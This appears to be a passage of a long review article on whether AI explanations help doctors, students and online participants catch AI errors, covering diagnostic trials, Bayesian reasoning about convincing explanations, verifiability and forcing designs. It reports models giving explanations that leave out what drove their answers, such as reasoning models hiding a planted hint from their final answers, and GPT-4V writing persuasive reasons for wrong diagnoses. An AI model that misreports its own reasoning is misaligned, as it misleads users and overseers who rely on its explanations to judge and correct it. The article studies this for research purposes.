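Formats that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written reasons still had the best average because right predictions outnumbered wrong ones by five to one. The average gain was about 7.7 points with written reasons, or (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) ÷ 12, and about 4.7 with the bare prediction. If the classifier had been right about only six of the 12, the same changes would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with written reasons and by 3.0 without them. The two formats would do equally well with a classifier that was right about 58 percent of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, similarly told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026) that a wrong prediction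 did more harm than a right one did good, and that people improved overall because the team had trained a very good model.

Across all formats, help from the AI mostly made people less likely to mistake a harmless mole for cancer. It raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11.1 points but on melanomas by only 0.5, which could easily be chance. Fewer false alarms mean less needless worry and fewer appointments, but that is worth much less than catching a cancer people would have missed.

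Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised people's results by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Neither difference was statistically significant alone (p = 0.18 and 0.11), but together they widened the gap between people's results with right and wrong predictions by 11.3 points, which was significant (p = 0.03). The trial therefore supports the conclusion that written reasons made lay people depend more on the AI, but its estimates of the separate gain and loss are less certain.

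### Reasons written for another model's prediction

The reasons came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images, rather than from the classifier. The researchers gave GPT-4V each photograph and the predicted diagnosis, and told it to explain the diagnosis to a lay person. It was to give short reasons based on the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and uneven color. Participants had learned the same rule in a tutorial.

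When the classifier mistook an irregular mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V generated an explanation supporting that diagnosis, partly because the mole's two halves did not match. Xu and colleagues found few invented features in these explanations. More often, GPT-4V applied one of the criteria to a feature that was only partly present or hard to see. Someone who knows the criteria but hasn't seen how irregular a harmless mole can look would have trouble finding fault with such a reason.

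GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier reached its prediction, and its prompt did not mention disagreeing. Its text could therefore offer arguments for the diagnosis, but not show how the classifier reached it. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone. A model that explained its own diagnosis might express more uncertainty on difficult cases. But in the prescribing experiment, GPT-4o explained its own recommendations, and those explanations also helped when the recommendations were right and hurt when they were wrong.

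Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 9 points more from written explanations than from similar photographs, and about 11 points more than from heat maps. Apparently, they found poor written explanations more persuasive than poor visual ones. When the classifier was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

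### Doctors who had little to lose

The other experiment tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. They looked at 12 photographs and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, most likely first. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. Naming a diagnosis was much harder than choosing between two answers, and Xu and colleagues warn that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

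The AI classified 79 percent of the photographs correctly on average, but only because the researchers selected them to reach that figure. In testing, its average accuracy across the four main conditions was 48 percent. Doctors would presumably gain much less from using it on unselected patients than they did in the trial.

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5 percent of the time. AI help raised this to about 33 percent. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written reasons, but the difference could be due to chance. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, which is true of the averages but isn't an established effect. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, whichever format they saw.

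Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the wrong advice. In Zewe's article, Xu says this is because clinicians form their own diagnosis first and use what they have learned to judge the AI's. But from their training alone, these physicians reached the wrong diagnosis almost nine times in ten, so that training was a poor standard for checking the AI on this task.

The physicians' accuracy was also too low for wrong advice to reduce it much. Each physician saw two or three photographs that the AI got wrong. If they were as accurate on these as on the rest, only about one in four would have diagnosed any of them correctly without the AI's advice. The others could have adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis every time without becoming less accurate. To measure resistance to wrong advice in an open-ended task, researchers have to count how often people adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis rather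 than rely on changes in accuracy.

The physicians were also reluctant to accept correct advice. They put the AI's diagnosis first in at most 42 percent of the cases it got right, and that figure assumes that all their correct answers with AI help came from those cases. The right diagnosis appeared somewhere among their three about 60 percent of the time, so many seem to have added the AI's suggestion below their own. People this cautious will seldom change a right answer to a wrong one, but this may be because they are generally reluctant to follow the AI. When the AI was right, written explanations helped physicians 10 points less than the prediction alone did (p = 0.11), and when it was wrong, the two formats gave similar results. If the explanations had any effect, they may have made the physicians more cautious.

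Written reasons did improve the physicians' sense of when they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held when the AI was wrong. This could be useful in a clinic, where a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can refer the patient to a specialist.

### Were the medical students more deferential?

To compare levels of experience, the researchers also showed 320 medical students the same photographs as the physicians. They classified people as deferential if the only photographs they got right with the AI's help were ones the AI also got right. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

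This definition does not distinguish deferring to the AI from not knowing the correct diagnosis. A physician who rejected every wrong suggestion but replaced each with another wrong diagnosis would still count as deferential. Given the physicians' unaided accuracy, about three-quarters of them would meet that part of the definition even if they never looked at the AI's advice. Students and physicians may therefore have differed only because physicians could correctly diagnose more of the photographs the AI got wrong.

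The same problem affects the finding that the most deferential users performed worst without help. Deferential lay people were right 65.8 percent of the time before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 72.5 percent for the others. Weaker participants were always more likely to answer incorrectly on both cases the AI got wrong, so some difference was bound to appear.

In the trial's detailed results, the deferential share did not fall steadily as clinical experience rose. Compared with people who had one to three years of experience, it was 4 points lower among those with five to ten years, 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20, and 3 points lower among those with more than 20. The 4-point and 3-point differences were not significant. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026), a university article about the trial, nevertheless describes resilience as scaling directly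 with clinical experience.

### When the AI's answer comes first

Half the participants in each experiment made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's diagnosis with the photograph, gave an answer, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. This gave both groups two chances to think about each case.

Seeing the AI first raised the share of lay people who deferred to it by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but the increase was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who read written reasons. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the experts' "firewall". But the trial had only about 19 physicians for each combination of format and order, so 19 points represents three or four people. The measure also has the flaw described above.

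The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either experiment. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their results are compatible with that advice but don't show that it would improve diagnoses.

### Radiologists with step-by-step explanations

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial of 101 US radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the answer without a list of options.

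One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The single-diagnosis advice sometimes included a brief rationale and averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations.

Radiologists given step-by-step AI explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those given a single diagnosis (p = 0.040). The advantage over a single diagnosis could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 14.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the explanations helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

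The study's own figures on when radiologists followed the advice do not support this. The table shows how often their diagnoses matched GPT-4's when it was right and differed when it was wrong. For the ranked list, only the top diagnosis counts.

| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90% with a correct explanation, 81% with an incorrect one | 75% with a correct explanation, 69% with an incorrect one |
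| Ranked list of five | 65% | 88% and 75% | 37% and 20% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 91% and 94% | 70%, all with incorrect explanations |

Radiologists who read step-by-step explanations overrode wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. The percentages and group sizes imply that they followed 28 of 92 wrong diagnoses, compared with 34 of 120 in the other group. They followed right diagnoses more often than the other group did, mainly when the explanation contained a mistake. Careful checking of the reasoning should have made them less willing to accept a diagnosis with a faulty explanation, but they accepted 94 percent of right diagnoses with faulty explanations and 91 percent of those with correct ones.

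These rates measure only whether an answer matched the advice. A radiologist who overrode a wrong diagnosis may have replaced it with another wrong one, so the explanations could still have helped people find the correct diagnosis after rejecting GPT-4's. The trial's conclusion would need evidence that they did.

### Better explanations or better advice?

Part of the advantage probably came from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got one more case right out of 20 when asked to reason step by step than when asked for a single diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so that one case could account for up to about 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

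Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of whether the advice was right. After they adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, accuracy was still higher with the step-by-step format (p = 0.016), which is the best evidence that the format itself mattered. But in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0 percent with step-by-step explanations and 89.6 percent with a single diagnosis, which was not a significant difference. This comparison was also less likely to detect an effect because it excluded the cases in which GPT-4's advice changed with the format.

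After adjusting for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points and no longer significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.081). Adjusting for time spent and the length of the advice and answers reduced it to about 2.5 points. This second adjustment may be too strict, since detailed reasoning takes up space and takes time to read. Even so, with only 23 or 24 radiologists in each of the two groups, the evidence that the explanations alone helped is modest.

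The researchers' conclusion fits the comparison with the ranked list better. Radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's top diagnosis in 63 to 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so people stop looking for others. The rates are hard to compare across formats because GPT-4's mistakes were not on exactly the same cases in each. Even so, these specialists were working in their own field and usually followed the advice when it was wrong.

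Other studies of clinicians had mixed results. In a *JAMA* study, University of Michigan researchers tested an AI that highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray behind its prediction. Clinicians still could not catch its bad advice, according to the university's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a small benefit for 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 79.9 percent with AI advice alone and 82.7 percent with explanations added. Explanations improved the results of 34 dermatologists, worsened those of 20 and left 22 unchanged. The accuracy averages combine cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

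### The more competent students lost more

If knowledge protects people, the more competent students in the prescribing experiment should have lost least when GPT-4o was wrong. Khanna and colleagues divided the students by how often the drug they first favored was right, and by how concentrated their first probabilities were. These are the average probabilities that each group finally gave to the right drug when the model recommended a wrong one:

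| Students | Without explanation | With explanation | Points lost | Proportion lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, unsure | 22.4% | 10.0% | 12.4 | 55% |
| More competent, confident | 18.4% | 12.5% | 5.9 | 32% |
| Less competent, confident | 8.6% | 4.9% | 3.7 | 43% |
| Less competent, unsure | 10.6% | 7.6% | 3.0 | 28% |

The paper emphasizes the 12.4-point loss among competent students who were unsure. Explanations slightly lowered this group's average accuracy even counting the cases in which the model was right. The largest overall benefit, 9.9 points, went to less competent students who were confident.

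Even with explanations, both competent groups still gave the right drug a higher probability than either of the less competent groups did. They lost more points largely because they started with more, and the groups differed much less clearly in the proportion they lost. The analysis was also exploratory, and when the model was wrong, the estimated extra harm to more competent students was 9.3 points with a standard error of 6.3, so it could be due to chance.

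### How much knowledge an explanation can displace

The results for doctors and students are easier to reconcile if the harm from a wrong explanation depends on how often people would otherwise have been right and how readily they give up those right answers. Lay people in the dermatology trial were right about 70 percent of the time without help. If they did equally well on the photographs the AI got wrong, a loss of 21.1 points means they gave up about 30 percent of their right answers. Physicians started at 11.5 percent, so giving up the same proportion would have lost them only about 3.5 points. The trial was far too small to detect such a loss reliably. For physicians who received wrong advice, its estimate of the effect of written reasons, compared with the bare prediction, ranged from 9 points worse to 15 points better.

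A misleading explanation can measurably reduce accuracy even when accuracy is low to begin with. EndoAI (2026) summarizes a trial in which medical students gave the right diagnosis 21 percent of the time without an explanation, 23 percent with a correct one and 9 percent with a misleading one. Both kinds of explanation raised their confidence by about the same amount. The misleading explanation cut the students' accuracy by more than half, which suggests that a partial medical education gives weak protection.

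The strength of a person's initial belief should also matter. In Khanna and colleagues' model, an explanation multiplies the odds on the recommended drug. Suppose an explanation for a wrong drug halves the odds on the right one relative to the alternatives, which is roughly the average effect on students who had first favored the right drug. Someone who gave the right drug a 95 percent chance would fall to about 90 percent, and someone who gave it 5 percent would fall to about 3. Someone at 60 percent would fall to 43, which is enough to change the decision.

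On this account, people with partial knowledge are the most exposed. Those who know very little have no right answer to abandon, and those who are sure of the right answer can keep it despite a persuasive argument against it. This would fit the large loss among competent but unsure students and the smaller loss among competent, confident ones. It would also make job titles a poor guide to who needs protection, because a primary care physician may know one rash well and another hardly at all.

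This remains a conjecture, partly because the trials used different tasks and measures. A better test would give the same cases to students, general physicians and specialists. It would include enough AI mistakes on cases that many of the specialists can diagnose alone. Researchers would record each person's first diagnosis and confidence, then count how often people adopted the AI's wrong answers and how often they rejected its correct ones. If specialists abandoned a smaller share of their correct diagnoses than the other groups did, without rejecting more correct advice, that would be much stronger evidence that expertise protects them.

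## Why can an explanation persuade without helping anyone check?

An explanation persuades without helping anyone check when it sounds about as convincing for a wrong answer as for a right one. The reader becomes more willing to accept the answer but learns little about whether it is right. Researchers have proposed several causes. The explanation may contain nothing the reader can check, or checking it may not seem worth the effort. Readers may also mistake fluent writing for competence, and the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer.

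### What a convincing explanation is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the condition exactly. Suppose an aid is right with probability p, and its explanations convince the reader with probability a when the answer is right and b when it is wrong. After a convincing explanation, the probability that the answer is right is

p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

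If a and b are equal, however high, they cancel out and leave p. Explanations that convinced everyone every time would therefore be useless for catching errors. The table shows two cases for an aid that is right 80 percent of the time.

| How often explanations convince | After a convincing explanation | After an unconvincing one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong | 72 right, 18 wrong (80% right) | 8 right, 2 wrong (80% right) |
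| 90% when it is right, 45% when it is wrong | 72 right, 9 wrong (89% right) | 8 right, 11 wrong (42% right) |

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. The reader accepts an answer if its explanation is convincing and otherwise picks the other answer. If explanations convince the reader 90% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong, the reader makes 74 correct decisions, fewer than the 80 they would get by accepting everything. If explanations for wrong answers convince the reader only 45% of the time, the reader makes 83 correct decisions and catches 11 of the 20 errors.

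This advantage shrinks as the aid improves. If the aid were right 90 percent of the time, an answer with an unconvincing explanation would still be right about 62 percent of the time. The reader would have reason to look more closely, but not to reject the answer outright.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) collected something close to ratings of how convincing explanations are, which Khanna and colleagues' prescribing experiment did not include. They asked high-school graduates to judge a language model's answers to questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. One group of 25 saw only the answers, and another 25 also saw an argument for each answer, written by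 a separate model.

Participants said whether each argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published figures imply that they said yes about 84 percent of the time when the answer was right and 82 percent when it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, a participant who thought an answer was 50 percent likely to be right should have raised that to about 51 percent after finding the argument helpful.

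Finding an argument helpful differs slightly from finding it convincing. People who saw the arguments accepted 74 percent of right answers and 58 percent of wrong ones, compared with 60 and 54 percent without them. Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Their acceptance figures are slightly more favorable than that description, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones, but each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments.

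### Explanations a reader can verify

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. In its main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check. If the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall, so a faulty route will almost never convince a careful reader.

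Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. But a failed check rules out only the proposed solution. If a route through a maze crosses a wall, a different route may work, so the person still has to look for one.

A list of influential features is much harder to use in this way. Suppose an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the rest. The same format can work well on another task. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence naming Ulm in a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check the answer. A format's usefulness therefore depends on the task, which may be one reason Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between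 explanation formats.

Answers that people can verify are useful even when they come from an AI that is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an image-labeling AI that is right 10 percent of the time, but whose explanations let people see at once when it is right. Someone who labels 80 percent of images correctly without help would accept the AI's correct answers and label the rest themselves, reaching an accuracy of 10 + 0.8 × 90 = 82 percent.

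Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from published studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination failed to beat both. In the remaining three, it beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This neat division is suspect because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. In a stricter test, people would rate how easily they could check each explanation before anyone saw how it affected decisions.

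### When checking is worth the effort

People may not check an explanation even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking as a choice that depends on the effort it takes and the benefit it brings. Suppose an aid is wrong a fifth of the time, and checking always leads to the right answer. If each right answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth 10 cents on average. If each earns 1 cent, a check is worth only 0.2 cents, and few people would bother with a difficult one.

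Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 percent of the time, close to the 83.5 percent people had achieved alone in pilot tests. The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares across. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, some also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and some read the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

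The paper reports coefficients from a statistical model instead of percentages. Their size suggests that they are log-odds, and the table converts them on that assumption.

| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in the odds of accepting a wrong exit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn route, against no explanation | Easy | 1.2 times | 0.2 to 9 |
| Drawn route, against no explanation | Medium | 2.5 times | 0.7 to 8 |
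| Drawn route, against no explanation | Hard | 5.7 times | 2.4 to 16 |
| Drawn route, against written directions | Medium | 5.1 times | 1.7 to 16 |
| Drawn route, against written directions | Hard | 5.1 times | 2.0 to 13 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze, against 1 cent | Hard | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 4.3 |

The drawn route clearly helped only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Written directions contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and in an exploratory analysis they were no better than no explanation. In another version, the drawn route changed color after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

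Participants in the last experiment could give up part of their pay to have an explanation. They gave up about 19 percent more for a drawn route than for written directions, although the amount at stake was under 2 cents. The effect of the bonus also matches what Loft and colleagues found with higher stakes.

The drawn route also increased accuracy in the hard mazes, so people had not simply become more suspicious. But every wrong explanation in these experiments had a visible flaw. The experiments therefore supplied the difference between a and b that Bayes' rule requires, and tested whether people would make the effort to use it. Few real explanations offer that opportunity. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take much less work to verify than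 doing the task would.

The researchers previously tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia passages, with the answer highlighted in the text. They saw no large effect and stopped early. They now think the task was too easy, because people could skim even five paragraphs for the relevant words. Fok and Weld would consider this kind of highlight conclusive. If a full study confirmed the result, it would suggest that verifiable explanations reduce errors only when they also save effort.

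### Fluent writing and apparent competence

People who can't or don't want to check an explanation may judge it by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people to estimate the likelihood that answers from three language models were right. Some answers came with an explanation of roughly 60 to 115 words, some with one of about 25 to 35 words, and some with only a statement of the model's confidence.

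People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they were more confident in the right one about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, so they contained useful information about which answers were doubtful that did not reach readers.

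Length is only a rough measure of fluency, and Steyvers and colleagues did not ask whether participants considered the longer answers more competent. Participants may instead have assumed that more detail meant more evidence. Matschak and colleagues found only a correlation between perceived transparency and perceived competence.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a third group saw the model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before giving its answer. Participants found 57 percent of these traces helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 83 percent of the arguments that the separate model wrote afterwards, even though those arguments had played no part in producing the answer.

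When people found a trace helpful, they judged 87 percent of the answers correct, but only about 55 percent were. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so they may have found a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A language model's explanation can be one without the other. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a reasoning trace may set out a valid path to the answer that differs from the computation the model performed.

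Researchers often test for faithfulness by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each model answered the questions first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favored that answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint.

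The models switched 10,276 times. According to an AI judge, their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, and the rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across models. A simpler keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers, which are what most users read. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and none of its answers.

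Leaving out the hint could make errors harder to catch. A reader who knows that an answer depends on an unnamed professor's opinion can discount that answer. If the model gives an argument about chemistry instead, the reader loses the clearest sign that something is wrong, and the wrong answer looks as well supported as a right one. Young's experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

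The rates also depend heavily on the scoring method. For the professor hint, the AI judge found acknowledgment in 54 percent of cases and a second method found it in 97 percent. Young suggests that models suppress the hint in their answers, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

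Readers may also misunderstand how a model uses its own reasoning text. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people a model's reasoning for simple math problems and asked which of four earlier sentences, if deleted, would change a later one. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent.

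In one problem about a runner, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier remark about breaking the problem down step by step, but deleting the sentence that gave the distance didn't affect it. All the models' final answers were correct, so the experiment doesn't show whether people miss errors when they misunderstand which sentence influenced which. People can also check the arithmetic without knowing this.

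In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a model's explanations of its own answers helped people predict how it would respond to altered questions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but that one way of prompting the models produced explanations that were closer to human reasoning and less faithful. Making an explanation more plausible can therefore make it less faithful to the model.

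An explanation can faithfully describe how a model reached its answer without exposing errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can faithfully describe the reasoning that led it to a wrong answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. If someone guesses a solution and then finds a proof, the proof is not a faithful account of how they got there, but it still shows that the solution is correct. Conversely, the weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation but are almost impossible to use for checking.

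Faithfulness matters more when the reader is looking for a flaw in how the AI reached its answer. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, provided the highlight shows what the model actually used.

### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts explain different parts of the problem. The difficulty and effort of checking can explain why people catch no more errors with an explanation than without one. When people catch fewer errors with an explanation, something about it, such as its fluency, must also be persuading them. Unfaithfulness helps explain why a wrong answer can come with plausible reasons.

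Most existing experiments cannot separate them. If participants on a flat fee read a polished argument for a wrong answer to a question they can't check, every account predicts that the argument will not help them reject it. Researchers would have to change one thing at a time:

| Change | Accounts that predict a difference | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay more for right answers | Cost of checking | People catch more errors, provided that they can check the explanation |
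| Write the same reasons less fluently, at the same length | Fluency | People accept fewer right and wrong answers |
| Replace invented reasons with equally polished, faithful ones | Unfaithfulness | People catch more errors when the model's real reason was visibly bad |
| Show evidence that settles the question, with no less to read | Verifiability | People catch more errors without rejecting more right answers |

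Fok and Weld suggest another test, which they did not run, in which people decide which of a maze's three exits is closest. They predict that drawing a route to the AI's chosen exit will not help much, because people still have to work out the other two distances. They expect that drawing the shortest route to every exit will help.

The cost-benefit account predicts the same result, since three routes save more work than one. The test could show whether a single route persuades people without helping them, but not whether verifiability or saved effort explains the result. The prediction also assumes that the three routes are the shortest, and the drawing would look just as complete if the AI had missed a shortcut to one exit.

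The Wikipedia task better separates Fok and Weld's account from that of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because the highlighted answer was conclusive but saved little work. The contrast is still limited, since Fok and Weld count ease of checking as part of verifiability. Their account differs mainly in giving less weight to rewards and to the difficulty of doing the task unaided.

### When a bad explanation sinks good advice

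A poor explanation can also lead someone to reject right advice. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", where XAI stands for explainable AI. They use "white-box paradox" for the opposite case, in which a plausible explanation leads someone to follow wrong advice, and "explainability paradox" for the two together.

In a test of the halo effect, 22 master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot. The advice was right on 13 puzzles, but for six of those the explanation was irrelevant. In one puzzle, the student had to find the word that didn't belong, and the chatbot correctly chose "flowers". The other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation described them as colors.

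Students did much worse when right advice came with an irrelevant explanation than when it came with a good one (p < 0.001). Since the advice was right in both cases, their extra mistakes must have come from abandoning it. Their confidence did not differ significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that students hadn't noticed anything wrong with the explanations. This makes it hard to believe that bad explanations made them wary.

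The good and bad explanations accompanied different puzzles, so the puzzles themselves may account for some of the difference, although the researchers report that the puzzles with bad explanations were easier. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, by contrast, radiologists followed correct diagnoses about equally often whether the step-by-step explanation was correct or faulty. People who know a subject well may be better at judging a conclusion separately from a bad argument for it.

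The students' mistakes may have been reasonable. All six pieces of wrong advice came with bad explanations, so advice with a good explanation was always right. Advice with a bad explanation was right half the time. The explanations were therefore highly informative, but a student who rejected the advice still had to solve the puzzle, and in a related study people working without the AI got slightly more than half of the answers wrong.

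## Which designs help people catch more errors?

Two kinds of design have led online participants to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice. One withholds the advice until people have had a chance to think, and the other links the answer to sources that can contradict it. Critiques written by a language model also help reviewers find more flaws, although some of those flaws are invented. Splitting a question into smaller ones has not raised accuracy overall, and showing two possible answers has helped mainly when the AI was right.

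To be worth using, any of these designs has to help people catch enough additional errors to justify the extra time and any correct output they reject as a result.

### Holding back the advice

Medicine and aviation use checklists and enforced pauses, known as cognitive forcing functions, to interrupt quick, habitual judgments at the moment of decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such steps with AI advice. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little carbohydrate.

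Some participants worked without the AI. Others immediately saw its suggestion, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each replacement would cut and how similar it would taste. In the three forcing designs, people got the same explanation, but they had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it and then revise.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Explained advice at once | Advice held back |
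|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Holding back the AI's advice raised error detection from 36 to 52 percent, but people chose the right ingredient in only about half of the cases where they rejected wrong advice. People who never saw the AI's suggestion did much better on the same meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with the advice held back and 72 percent when they saw it at once. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from catching errors. Participants still became better at telling right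 advice from wrong (d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5), so they had not simply become more reluctant to agree.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were less willing to use them, but the differences were significant only among people who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. In that group, trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44.

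Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefits people who enjoy thinking hard (those high in "need for cognition"). Their results for the first choice, which ingredient to replace, only weakly support this. When the AI was wrong, correct choices rose with forcing from 8 to 29 percent in that group and from 9 to 26 percent among the others. The groups differed more clearly on the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, but neither got more than 11 percent of those decisions right when the AI was wrong.

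The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether making people wait works as well as making them answer first. Participants also weren't asked to think of reasons why the AI might be wrong, although *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment that way. In the later dermatology trial, answering before seeing the AI's diagnosis did not significantly change final accuracy.

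### Showing the evidence

A system can also show people the documents behind an answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI labeled each claim true or false, getting four wrong, and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open the two documents the AI had used, and had five minutes to choose between using its verdict and doing more research.

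One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third read only a restatement of the verdict and percentage. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The first group read that the claim misrepresented a quotation, and that a windmill on a good site could generate that much in three years or less. The second group read a list of phrases from the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim, which some participants found confusing.

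| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

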